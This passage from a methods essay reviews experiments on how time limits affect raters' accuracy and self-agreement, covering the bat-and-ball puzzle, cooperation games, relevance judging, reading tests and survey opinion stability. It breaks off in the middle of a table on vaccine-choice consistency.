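The model keeps *v* constant, but in real deliberation it can change. Someone who suddenly sees the trick in the bat-and-ball puzzle has reversed its sign partway through. Raters may also lean towards one answer before they see any evidence. *Duration discrimination* describes the standard version of the model, which allows for this by letting the total start nearer to one barrier. Suppose a rater has no evidence either way but starts 0.25 above the middle, perhaps from a habit of choosing the reply on the left. With *a* = 0.5 they choose that reply 75% of the time, and with *a* = 2 only 56%. Their self-agreement falls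 from 62.5% to about 51%, because deliberating longer weakens the effect of the habit and there is no evidence to guide the choice instead.

### Ways to vary the time

An experimenter can avoid the confounding by randomly assigning deliberation time, either to raters or to the items each rater sees. The common designs estimate different effects.

| Design | What it estimates | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
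| Deadline | The effect of having less time than usual | Raters miss the limit, or guess because they haven't finished reading |
| Forced delay, then an immediate answer | The effect of a wait of that length | Raters wait without thinking |
| Free time after a minimum | The effect of preventing quick answers | Raters who already took longer than the minimum carry on as before |
| Quick answer, then another | How each rater's answer changes after more thought | The first answer influences the second, or the deadline spoils the first |
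| Return after a day | The combined effect of a second look and the interval | Raters remember their answer, learn something new or don't come back |

Many experiments compare a deadline with a delay and attribute the difference to extra thought. Isler and Yilmaz (2022) showed in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* that this is a mistake unless another group works at its own pace. They randomly assigned 3,667 British adults to 18 groups and gave everyone five reasoning questions, including the bat and ball. The two conditions they called delays set a minimum time, after which people could take as long as they liked.

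| Group | Median time per question | Average number correct, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | about 18 s | 2.2 |
| 5 s deadline | 7 s | 1.5 |
| 10 s deadline | 9 s | 1.6 |
| At least 10 s | 20 s | 2.2 |
| At least 20 s | 28 s | 2.3 |
| Answered twice: first answer, 5 s deadline | 9 s | 1.6 |
| Answered twice: final answer, at least 10 s | 14 s more | 2.1 |

The 20-second minimum slowed people by about 10 seconds compared with the group that had no limit, but did not improve their scores. They scored about 50% higher than people with a 5-second deadline only because the deadline lowered scores. Without the no-limit group, that difference would have looked like a benefit of extra time. The 10-second minimum hardly tested extra time, since people without a limit already took about 18 seconds. A longer wait, or questions on which people normally rush, could give a different result.

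Besides cutting thinking short, the deadlines increased the number of answers that were neither correct nor the tempting mistake, which suggests that some people were guessing or misreading. Experimenters therefore need to account for reading time when they set a deadline. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, asked a separate group of 52 people to read the problems without solving them and then click on any answer. This took 2.9 seconds on average for one type of problem and 2.6 seconds for the other, so they set the limit at 3 seconds. Earlier experiments with wordier problems had needed a limit of 12 seconds, which leaves a fast reader plenty of time to think. *Intuition or Deliberation?* instead describes a limit of about half the average time people take without a deadline. Either method has to be repeated for every new task, from solving a logic puzzle to deciding whether a document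 answers a search query.

Raters can also get around a deadline by thinking before the clock starts. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* raises this objection to experiments that put the instructions on an untimed screen and the decision on the next one. It addressed the problem by starting the clock on the instruction screen.

Asking each person for a quick answer and then a second one shows whether that person's answer changes, which a comparison of group averages can't show. If people who solve a problem correctly take longer than people who fall for the tempting answer, as *Slower is not always better* found for the bat-and-ball problem, they may have corrected a first mistake or reached the right answer by a slower route. Bago and De Neys designed their experiments to separate these possibilities. One of their problems describes a group of 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and asks whether a "strong"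 member of the group is more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The description suggests a boxer, but the group has far more engineers. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, rated their confidence, saw the problem again and answered with no time limit.

In the first of four experiments, Bago and De Neys only told people to answer quickly. In the others they imposed the 3-second deadline, gave people something to hold in memory, or did both, to make reflection before the first answer less likely. The results hardly varied between the experiments. People often gave the correct answer first, quickly and with high confidence. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, later work also found that the great majority of people whose final answer is correct had given it from the start. For these puzzles, extra time mostly confirmed people's first answers rather than correcting them.

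With this design, as with any immediate second look, people may just repeat their first answer, and in Isler and Yilmaz's version the screen reminded them what it was. Their final answers were more accurate than the first ones they gave under a deadline, but no more accurate than those of people who answered once at their own pace. The extra time may therefore only have undone the effect of the deadline. To detect this, researchers need a group that answers only once, with no time limit. Researchers can also use the design for questions with no correct answer, but then it shows only whether opinions change, not whether they improve. In *Reasoning about climate change*, for example, people rated their agreement with arguments twice, on a scale from 0 to 100.

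Recorded response times are a better check that the treatment changed anything than asking raters whether they thought harder. When Isler and Yilmaz told one group to rely on reason, its members reported much more reflection than the untreated groups but scored the same. Response times still don't show whether raters spent the time thinking or waiting.

None of these comparisons measures self-agreement under different time allowances. To measure it, raters in both groups have to judge the same items twice, with the same interval between sessions. Each rater needs the same time allowance in both sessions. If only the group with more time came back the next day, the experiment could not separate the effect of extra time from the effect of judging the items again. Some of the items should have known answers so that the experiment also measures accuracy.

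### Dropping people who miss the deadline

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people are more generous when they have to decide quickly. In one of their experiments, students in groups of four each received $4 and chose how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each dollar in the fund returned only 50 cents to the person who gave it, so a selfish player would keep everything. Some students had to decide within 10 seconds, while the others had to wait at least 10 seconds. The students under time pressure contributed 15.3 percentage points more of their money, which fitted the idea that cooperation is intuitive and that reflection makes people more selfish.

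That figure leaves out everyone who broke the time rule, including about half of the people under time pressure. With everyone included, the difference was 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 19.0. In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. In the time-pressure group, 65.9% answered too late, while 7.5% of the delay group answered too early. The difference was −0.4 points with everyone included and 10.4 points among those who obeyed the time rule.

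An invented example shows how dropping people can produce such a gap even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose a third of the population decides quickly and gives 70% of its money, while the other two-thirds decide slowly and give 55%. Before anyone is dropped, the time-pressure and delay groups both give 60% on average. Only the quick third meets the deadline, so dropping the rest raises the time-pressure group's average to 70%. Nearly everyone can obey an instruction to wait, so the delay group's average stays at 60%. The resulting 10-point gap looks like an effect of time pressure. In the original experiments, too, faster deciders tended to give more.

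Keeping everyone preserves the random assignment, but it estimates the effect of telling people to hurry, which may be smaller than the effect of actually hurrying. Rand defended the exclusions by arguing that late responders hadn't received the treatment. The argument is sound in principle, but it can't explain the replication's result. The upper end of its confidence interval is 1.9 points, so if the deadline affected only the 34% who met it, the effect on them could be as large as 1.9/0.34, or about 5.5 points, which is about half of 10.4. The deadline also affected late responders. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, people under time pressure took 12 to 15 seconds on average, compared with 22 to 34 seconds in the delay group.

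A better solution is to get people to comply. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, let participants practise with the on-screen slider and paid them their game earnings only if they kept to the time rule. About 90% of those given a deadline met it, and 93% of those told to wait did so. With short instructions, time pressure raised contributions by 7.4 points with everyone included and 7.1 without the rule-breakers, so excluding them hardly changed the result. Isler and colleagues took this increase as support for intuitive cooperation. The evidence is fairly weak, because the confidence interval for the 7.4-point estimate just includes zero, although a rank-based test was significant. With long instructions, the difference was −0.5 points, and they had predicted that such instructions would remove the effect by making everyone reflect.

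Later studies of the same kind of game give less support to the idea that haste makes people more generous. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* reports similarly high compliance among nearly 1,400 people, who contributed an average of 6.31 of 10 tokens under time pressure and 6.43 after a delay. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure made people less cooperative. Any effect of haste on generosity is probably small or limited to certain conditions, and the early estimate was large mainly because of the exclusions.

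High compliance can also mean that the time limit was too long. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, anyone who took more than 5 seconds had to repeat the trial, and 92% of the time-pressure group never exceeded the limit in the cooperation task. But people without a limit took a median of only 3.6 seconds, so the limit would have constrained fewer than half of them. Repeating the trial also gives late responders a second look at the question, which the limit was meant to prevent.

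Dropping items can cause the same bias in a labelling experiment. If the software discards answers that arrive after 20 seconds, the hardest items will disappear mostly from the deadline group, and its remaining labels will look more accurate and stable than they should. It is better to accept late answers, record how late they were and analyse every item in its assigned group.

### How many repeats a test needs

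Suppose raters match their own earlier labels 74% of the time at their usual pace, as in the experiments in the previous section, and an organiser wants to know whether more time would raise this to 79%. Under the simple model in that section, this would mean that the chance of departing from one's usual answer fell from about 15% to 12%. In the drift-diffusion model, this improvement would take about 30% more decision time if every item had the same *v*.

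For two groups of equal size, the number of independent repeats needed in each is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of self-agreement. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With 0.74 and 0.79, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.192 + 0.166)/0.0025, or about 1,120 repeats in each group. Each repeat takes two judgments of one item, so the experiment needs about 4,480 judgments in total. With only 200 repeats in each group, it would miss the improvement nearly four times in five. A rise of 10 points, from 74% to 84%, would need only about 260 repeats in each group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

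These numbers hold only if the repeats are independent. If each rater repeats *m* items and the correlation between outcomes from the same rater is *r*, the organiser should multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 50 items each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, and each group needs nearly 3,900 repeats from 78 raters. Recruiting more raters for fewer items each reduces the multiplier. Giving every rater both time allowances, on different randomly chosen items, also reduces it, because each rater then serves as their own comparison. But a rater who has just hurried through one batch may keep up the pace in the next.

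*Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* recommends analysing speed and accuracy together with a model such as drift-diffusion, which can give considerably more statistical power from the same number of answers. This is harder in an experiment on time limits, because a deadline or minimum time partly determines the response times that the model is fitted to.

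## Setting time for questions with a checkable answer

When a question has a checkable answer, a test of extra time can measure accuracy as well as stability. Much of the evidence comes from relevance judging, in which a rater reads a document and decides whether it answers a search query. Researchers use these judgments to evaluate search engines, and lawyers make the same kind of judgment when they look for every document relevant to a case. A single project can need tens of thousands of judgments, so a few extra seconds on each raise the cost significantly.

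*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reported that limiting raters' time improved their labels, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document. Maddalena's fuller account in the doctoral thesis *Crowdsourcing Relevance* suggests that the improvement may have come from making hasty raters look at each document for longer.

### Limits of up to 50 seconds

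The documents came from TREC, a US workshop that supplies test material for search systems. Crowdworkers in the United States and India graded each document on a four-level scale, from not relevant to highly relevant. Maddalena combined several raters' grades by majority vote and compared the result with reference labels that Sormunen had collected earlier, using kappa to measure quality.

In the first experiment, raters took as long as they liked. The median was 13 seconds, and a quarter of the judgments took less than 7. Kappa was 0.50 for the American raters and 0.47 for the Indian ones. Another experiment used the same documents but hid each one after 15 or 30 seconds, though raters could answer sooner. Kappa was 0.49 and 0.47 for the Americans under the two limits, and 0.50 and 0.48 for the Indians, so the limits made almost no difference to agreement.

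The thesis nevertheless reports an improvement in this experiment, based on TREC's own yes-or-no labels. But the figures it gives for unlimited time, 0.28 and 0.24, seem to be for single raters, not majority votes. Most of the improvement disappears when majority votes are compared, since they scored 0.34 and 0.36 without a limit and 0.38 and 0.35 under the 15-second limit.

The clearest gain came in the last experiment, which showed each document for a set time and did not let raters answer until that time was up. Total viewing time across all raters was fixed at 150 seconds per document, so shorter displays allowed more raters.

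| Display time | Raters per document | Kappa, US raters | Kappa, Indian raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 10 s | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 16.7 s | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 21.5 s | 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25 s | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 s | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 37.5 s | 4 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 50 s | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

With 30 seconds, the American raters reached 0.61, compared with 0.50 when they chose their own pace. However, an exact display time imposes a delay as well as a deadline. Someone who would normally have moved on after 7 seconds had the document in front of them for 30. Since a deadline alone had changed little, the delay is the likelier cause of the gain. The experiments ran separately, with different raters, so the comparison between them isn't conclusive.

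The peak at 25 to 30 seconds is also not very distinct. Kappa jumps up and down between neighbouring display times, and the decline after 30 seconds partly reflects the smaller number of raters. If raters err independently, a majority of five who are each right 70% of the time will be right 84% of the time, while a majority of three who are each right 72% of the time will be right only 81%. With a fixed budget, a longer look can therefore make each label more accurate but the majority less accurate, because there are fewer raters. When Maddalena used three raters at every display time, quality rose until about 30 seconds and then levelled off, which is better evidence of where the gain from a longer look stops.

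A true deadline could still help in some jobs. Maddalena suggests that too much time encourages distraction and attracts lazy workers. A visible clock may keep people's attention on the document, and a limit also removes very slow judgments from people who are doing something else. In the untimed experiment, judgments that took roughly 5 to 25 seconds agreed most with the reference labels. As in other such comparisons, raters chose their own times, which weakens the evidence.

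### Fewer wrong acceptances, more misses

In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) tested deadlines more directly. Forty-eight people, nearly all students, each judged the relevance of 120 news articles across six topics. The time limit was 15, 30 or 60 seconds per article, depending on the batch. Half of the articles were relevant according to the reference labels. Each article disappeared when its time ran out, but raters could answer before or after that.

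| Limit | Average time used | Accuracy | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 9 s | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 s | 12 s | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 s | 17 s | 72% | 64% | 23% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Rahbariasl and Smucker (2019), in *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing*, used the same limits with 60 participants and also found no significant effect on quality. These results don't rule out a small effect. The thesis has 1,920 judgments under each limit. Even if they were all independent, the margin of error on the 2-point difference would be about 3 points, so a true gain of 5 points would fit the data.

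The results also don't show what a full minute of reading would achieve, because raters with a 60-second limit used only 17 seconds on average, 8 more than raters with a 15-second limit. Most people stopped looking before the deadline even under the shortest limit, which only about 18% of judgments ran over.

The kinds of error raters made also changed with time, which accuracy alone does not show. With more time, raters accepted significantly fewer irrelevant articles. They also seemed to reject slightly more relevant ones, though this could be chance. In a batch of 100 articles, half of them relevant, raters given up to 15 seconds would wrongly accept 15 and miss 16, while those given up to 60 seconds would wrongly accept about 12 and miss 18. These figures show raters becoming stricter with time, although Rahbariasl describes them as becoming more liberal.

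Whether stricter raters are an improvement depends on the documents. Suppose only 10 of the 100 articles are relevant and the error rates stay the same. The 60-second raters would then make about 24 errors and the 15-second raters about 30, because there are many more irrelevant articles to accept by mistake. But the error rates might change. Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, found that when relevant documents were this rare, raters who saw them last made more false acceptances than raters who saw them first. A lawyer who must not miss a relevant document might still prefer the faster raters, because they missed slightly fewer.

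### When the editor is wrong

Both sets of experiments count a judgment as correct if it matches an official assessor's label. These labels are a reasonable standard, but assessors make mistakes and disagree about the threshold for relevance. Sormunen's and TREC's labels for Maddalena's documents agreed at a kappa of only 0.55 to 0.77, depending on which of the four levels counted as relevant. The American raters' 0.61 falls inside that range, though the scales differ, so their score may have had little room to rise with more time.

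Errors in the reference labels also make any true improvement look smaller. For yes-or-no labels, suppose a fraction *e* of the reference labels are wrong, for reasons that have nothing to do with the raters' own errors. A rater whose true accuracy is *a* will then appear to have an accuracy of:

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

If 10% of the reference labels are wrong, a real improvement from 70% to 80% will look like a rise from 66% to 74%. Rahbariasl argues that comparisons between the time limits remain valid because everyone saw the same documents. If the reference errors are random, the comparisons do show the correct direction of an effect. But if the assessor missed a relevant sentence near the end of a long article, hurried raters will miss it too and be scored as correct, while a rater who reads to the end will be scored as wrong. Extra time can then improve the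 labels but lower their measured accuracy.

Neither set of experiments had raters judge the same document twice, so neither measures self-agreement. Maddalena measured agreement between raters and found an intraclass correlation of 0.28 with 6 seconds, 0.30 with 30 seconds and 0.41 with 50 seconds. Raters agreed most at 50 seconds, when the American majority vote matched the reference labels rather poorly. They may have agreed on mistakes or on answers better than the assessor's, or the match may have been poor because only three raters voted.

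### What raters do with the time

Raters judging relevance spend most of their time reading. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) had crowdworkers click a button when they had finished reading and were ready to judge. Each judgment took 24 seconds on average, with less than 3 of those seconds after the click. Raters presumably decide while they read, so more time mainly gives them a better chance of finding the passage that answers the question.

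If so, showing raters the passage should work as well as giving them more time. For half of the batches in Rahbariasl's experiment, raters saw only the paragraph that software ranked most relevant, instead of the full article. With these excerpts and a 15-second limit, raters were right 72% of the time and took less than 9 seconds. With full articles and a 60-second limit, they were also right 72% of the time but took 21 seconds. However, the software was trained on the official relevance labels, so a project that starts without labels may get worse excerpts.

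Time should matter more when the evidence is spread across a long text than in a news article, which is short enough to skim and often makes its subject clear in the first lines. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) presents a reading test built from stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. Writers read each text in full and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about it. Five raters then tried each question, with no time limit for reading the question and the options. They saw the text for only 40 seconds, during which they could search it for keywords, and then had 5 seconds to answer. Other raters read the whole text first and answered with no time limit.

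The timed raters got 48.2% of the questions right. Untimed raters chose the official answer 91.2% of the time, but their own votes had helped to determine that answer. In a later check, which gives a cleaner figure, three new raters answered each of 367 questions, and their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of time either, because a majority vote is usually more accurate than one person. Still, the gap of over 40 points is far too large for these complications to explain.

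The gap in accuracy between timed and untimed raters is weak evidence about reading questions in general, because Pang and colleagues set out to create it. They paid writers a bonus for each question that most timed raters missed and most untimed raters answered correctly. The results show that people can write questions for which extra time makes a large difference, but not how common such questions are in ordinary work.

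The same raters did much better under the same limit on questions that Pang and colleagues added to check that people were trying, getting 83.8% right. A quick search could answer some of these, such as who spoke a particular line, and others had wrong options that were clearly improbable. The raters also improved with practice on the main questions, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search. The time a question needs therefore depends on the rater's skill as well as on the text.

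The untimed raters took 50 to 60 minutes for a text with 20 questions, or only about 3 minutes per question, because they read the text only once. The timed raters got a different text with every question. An organiser who has several questions about one long document can get a full reading with much less rater time by giving all of them to the same rater.

### Where the gain stops

A simple model connects these results. Suppose a rater who has not yet found the deciding evidence is right with probability *g*, and a rater who has found it is right with probability *c*. If *F*(*t*) is the chance of finding it within time *t*, then:

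accuracy = *g* + (*c* − *g*) × *F*(*t*)

For the reading test, *g* is 25% if raters guess among the four options, and *c* is about 91%. An accuracy of 48.2% then means that raters found the evidence in 45 seconds for about 35% of the main questions. The same calculation gives about 89% for the easily searched questions. It is rough, since people can often rule out an option without finding the answer, but it shows that accuracy can stop rising either because raters have found nearly all of the evidence or because they can't find the rest however long they look.

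GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, illustrates the second reason. Highly skilled people from other fields spent an average of more than half an hour on each question, with full access to the web, but got only 34% right (guessing would give 25%). Experts in the relevant field got 65%. The non-experts had far more time than the untimed readers of the stories, and the web contains much graduate-level science, but they couldn't learn enough of a new subject in that time to recognise the evidence or reason from it. The questions were designed to be hard for non-experts, so the low score doesn't show that web research is useless for ordinary questions.

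People can also fail reasoning puzzles because they never doubt the tempting answer, so they have no reason to use extra time to check it. The bat-and-ball problem supplies all the information needed and requires only easy arithmetic, yet the 20-second minimum in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment did not improve scores over working at one's own pace. A persuasive but wrong AI answer can mislead a reviewer in the same way.

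### Items that gain and items that lose

A single time limit for a whole job hides these differences between items. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) looked for them in a task where crowdworkers saw a name from a news article and decided whether a web address described the thing named. The paper examined 13 items for which the right answer was yes and which had more than ten judgments each. Raters who took longer were significantly more likely to be right on three items and significantly less likely on two. There was no clear relationship on the other eight.

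Thirteen tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce less than one false positive on average, so the five significant results are probably not all due to chance. The other eight items are harder to interpret because, with 11 judgments, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant. The tests could easily have missed a moderate benefit from time.

The content of the items suggests why they differ. "Southern Avenue" could refer to many places, and a rater may have to open the linked page to find out which one it means, while an address ending in "Switzerland" needs only a glance. People who take a long time on such an easy item may be distracted or confused. Since the times weren't assigned at random, their errors don't show that the extra time did any harm.

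Venanzi and colleagues used the pattern to combine labels. Their method estimates a plausible range of times for each item, along with each rater's reliability, and gives little weight to raters who often seem to answer without really trying. Its classifications were up to 11% more accurate than those of existing methods. The ranges have to be specific to the task, because total working time is a crude guide to quality. In the experiment by Qarout and colleagues, nobody who spent less than 500 seconds on 30 documents, or about 17 seconds each, reached 80% accuracy, but most of those who took longer scored between 60% and 100%. A minimum time might have excluded some careless raters but wouldn't have identified the good ones.

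### Ten minutes or thirty

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) randomly assigned much longer times to a harder task. In the study, 393 people played council members in a city whose water supply a company had polluted. They had 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and to write an essay on whether to accept the company's offer. Some could also use a chatbot that had access to the documents. Afterwards, participants saw only the documents' titles and rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and position on the offer.

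Among people without the chatbot, the extra 20 minutes raised the share of correct ratings from 36.9% to 45.3% and the share of factual statements correctly marked as right or wrong from 50.0% to 57.9%. Their average essay score improved more, from 2.75 points to 5.76, mostly because the essays contained more valid arguments from the documents.

Some of the improvement in the ratings may reflect how many documents people had read, since an unread document counted as a wrong rating. Some may reflect memory, because the documents were no longer on the screen. The answer key is also debatable in places. It lists the chemical workers' union, which supported the company, as trustworthy and the campaign group that opposed it as untrustworthy, but a careful reader could disagree and would lose marks.

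In a pilot study, people with no time limit took about 20 minutes on average. The experiment compared 10 minutes with 30 and had no untimed group. As in the experiments that compared a deadline with a delay, much of the difference could therefore be harm from rushing. Thirty minutes may have been no better than the 20 that people would have chosen on their own.

Zhi and colleagues also found that people without the chatbot wrote more one-sided essays when they had 30 minutes instead of 10. The average difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer rose from 2.49 to 4.41. The researchers suggest that long independent thinking can entrench a one-sided view. But the average total number of arguments also rose, from 3.03 to 5.12, so the difference was 82% of the total with 10 minutes and 86% with 30. The essays were very one-sided in both groups, and the extra time mostly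 made them longer.

People who had the chatbot throughout gained less from the extra time. Their essay scores rose from 3.49 to 4.71, and their correct ratings from 34.1% to 39.5%. When they had 30 minutes instead of 10, they produced hardly any more arguments that weren't in the chatbot's replies. People without the chatbot produced about two more arguments with the extra time. Both groups had the same access to the documents, so having the evidence and time to read it was not enough to make people look for it.

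### A rule for setting the time

More time improves accuracy when raters can find the deciding evidence but need time to do so. This explains why people could answer questions about a long story after reading it but not after skimming it, why half an hour on the web helped non-experts little with graduate-level science questions, and why some short documents need only a few seconds. The rule doesn't determine how many seconds a new job needs, because that depends on the texts, the raters and how willing the raters are to keep looking.

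An organiser can find that number with a pilot on items whose answers have been carefully checked. The organiser should randomly assign raters to several time allowances, including one with no limit, and separate the results by type of item. Any time beyond the point where accuracy levels off is wasted. If accuracy is still low at that point, raters need something other than time, such as an excerpt, a source or training, or the items need an expert. Suppose raters get 60% of medical questions right after one minute and 61% after five. The extra four minutes would yield only one more correct answer per hundred, and the money paid for them would probably be better spent on a doctor.

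## Setting time for opinions, values and tastes

Researchers can't score an opinion on government spending as right or wrong, so they have to judge the effect of extra time by whether people give the same answer when asked again, contradict themselves less or later act on what they said.

### Did people have an opinion at all?

Converse's 1964 claim came from a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the dispute that followed and puts the correlations between interviews at 0.3 to 0.5. Answers four years apart typically correlated as highly as answers two years apart. Converse thought this ruled out ordinary changes of mind, because those should add up over time. He concluded that some people held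 fixed opinions, while the rest had none and chose more or less at random. On the most abstract question, the second group made up as much as 80% of the public.

People answer questions they know little about. In one study that Smith cites, between 14% and 47% of the people who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. A 1978 survey asked Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who said they didn't know was 4.7% when the question left that option out and 22.4% when it was offered. Without the option, many of the extra 18% might have guessed, though someone with a weak view might also welcome an excuse not to state it.

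Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. If a question and its answer categories are vague, a person with a steady opinion may land in a different category each time. Achen estimated the size of this error, corrected for it, and found that nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. A simplified version of the correction uses the correlations between three interviews. It assumes that the errors are random and equally large each time, and that any real change between the second and third interviews doesn't depend on earlier changes:

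reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃/*r*₁₃

stability of the underlying opinion = *r*₁₂/reliability

If all three correlations are 0.4, the reliability is 0.4 and the stability is 0.4/0.4 = 1. Underlying opinions have not changed, although 60% of the variance in the answers is noise. If the four-year correlation were 0.36, the reliability would be 0.44 and the stability 0.9, so some people's underlying opinions would have changed.

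Random error also weakens the measured correlations between opinions. In *Multiple Measures*, Ansolabehere attributes to random error about half of the variation in answers on political issues, but only about a seventh of the variation in party identification. If an issue and party identification correlate at 0.30, correcting for this error by dividing by √(0.50 × 0.86) raises the correlation to 0.46. The size of the correction depends heavily on the estimate of error, and *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* puts random error lower, at 23% of the variance.

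The correction can't settle the dispute, because Converse's account produces the same correlations. If 40% of people always give the same answer and 60% answer at random each time, the correlation is 0.4 over any interval. Converse therefore looked at people who had changed sides between the first two interviews. If they were all guessing, their second and third answers should be unrelated. The data fitted this prediction almost perfectly on the question about government's role in power and housing.

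This test shows very little, though, when a question has only two answers. The third answer of someone who has switched must match either their first or their second. If people agree with themselves as often over four years as over two, it will match each of them half the time, whether the switchers are guessing or have steady leanings that the question measures badly. Converse's questions offered more than two answers, which makes the test somewhat more informative.

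Comparing how stable different people's answers are gives better evidence of why answers change. If people are guessing, instability should be concentrated among those who know little about politics, whereas vague questions should make everyone's answers less stable. Achen found only slight differences between kinds of people. Feldman and Zaller each later used knowledge tests to measure political awareness and found that better-informed people's answers varied less. Some of the instability therefore seems to come from the respondents, although bad wording could also affect uninformed people more.

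### Answers as samples

Converse and Achen both assumed that a person who has an opinion has one fixed opinion. Zaller and Feldman (1992) dropped that assumption in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They argue that people have reasons, called considerations, for favouring each side of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, a few considerations come to mind, especially ones the person has thought about recently, and the person answers by averaging them.

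One respondent, a teacher, strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Both answers could be sincere, because the teacher had opinions about both schools and the size of government, and the spending question brought a different one to mind each month.

The three accounts differ on when and why extra time should help. On Converse's account, people with no opinion have nothing to retrieve, so their answers should stay random unless they use the time to form a view or to admit that they have none. On Achen's account, time helps only if people use it to work out what a vague question means, and rewriting the question would probably help more. On Zaller and Feldman's account, time should help more generally, because people who recall more considerations get a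 fairer sample of what they think.

The table shows the size of that gain for two people, if each draws considerations from memory independently and gives the answer that most of them support.

| Considerations recalled | Chance of usual answer, 80/20 mix | Self-agreement, 80/20 mix | Self-agreement, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 81% | 50% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 50% |

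Someone with a clear leaning becomes much steadier. Someone who is evenly torn gains nothing, however long they think.

Zaller and Feldman tested the prediction in 1987. Interviewers asked 457 people about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and interviewed 360 of them again a month later. A randomly chosen group answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The second group said what the main ideas in the question brought to mind before answering it. The second group made more comments, 3.7 per question compared with 2.9, and about three-quarters of them expressed some conflict on each issue, compared with 36% to 48% of the first group. But their answers were no more stable between the two interviews. The table shows the correlations between the interviews, averaged over the three questions.

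| Political awareness | Answered first | Thought aloud first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Middle | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| High | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Thinking aloud seems to have made most people less consistent, but a flaw in the experiment could produce the same pattern. Only the group that answered first had an explicit option to say that the issue didn't interest them. Among the least aware people, 38% of that group gave no opinion, compared with 4% of the group that thought aloud. If everyone who would have taken the option answered at random when it was missing, they would make up about a third of the least aware people who thought aloud. They would dilute a correlation of 0.68 to about 0.44, close to the 0.47 in the table, so the flaw could explain the whole drop. For the most aware people, the same calculation predicts about 0.58, so extra thought may have helped them a little, but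 each of the underlying correlations comes from only 32 to 51 of them.

Another of their results suggests why thinking harder on one occasion might do little. The people who changed their answers were those whose considerations conflicted between the interviews. People who expressed conflicting considerations within a single interview were hardly more likely than others to change. Once the teacher had read the question as one about schools, another five minutes would probably have produced more thoughts about schools, whereas considering it again a month later brought up the other side.

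### A night to think about the price

Economists use surveys to estimate what people would pay for things that aren't yet on sale, such as a piped water supply. The interviewer describes the product, names a price and usually wants an answer within minutes. In 1992, Whittington and colleagues reported an experiment in Nigeria in which half of the respondents had a night to think before answering. Those given the extra time were willing to pay about 37% less for public taps and 32% less for private connections than people who answered at once.

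*Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"* (Cook, Jeuland and colleagues, 2011) reviews this experiment and later ones. In the Philippines, a night's thought lowered the amounts people offered for better sanitation and removed the influence of the first price the interviewer mentioned. In Ghana the effect was weak, and appeared only for sewer connections among households that already had piped water. Cook and colleagues then combined their own surveys about new cholera and typhoid vaccines in India, Bangladesh, Mozambique and Vietnam. With a night to think, the amount people would pay for their own vaccine fell by an average of 41%, or 36% without one estimate from Vietnam in which the value fell below zero. Few of the comparisons at single prices were statistically significant, but the fall was significant in every model that adjusted for respondents' characteristics.

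The Vietnamese survey also tested whether people contradicted themselves less when they had time to think. Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines*, gave 400 people in the city of Hue six cards each. On each card, people chose a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine or neither, and the vaccines varied in price and level of protection. A choice was inconsistent if, for example, it reversed an earlier one or favored a vaccine at a higher price over the same vaccine at a lower price. Half completed the cards during the interview and could revise their answers overnight, while the other half took the cards home before completing them.

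| Out of 200 people | Answered at once | Same people, after revising | Had a night first |
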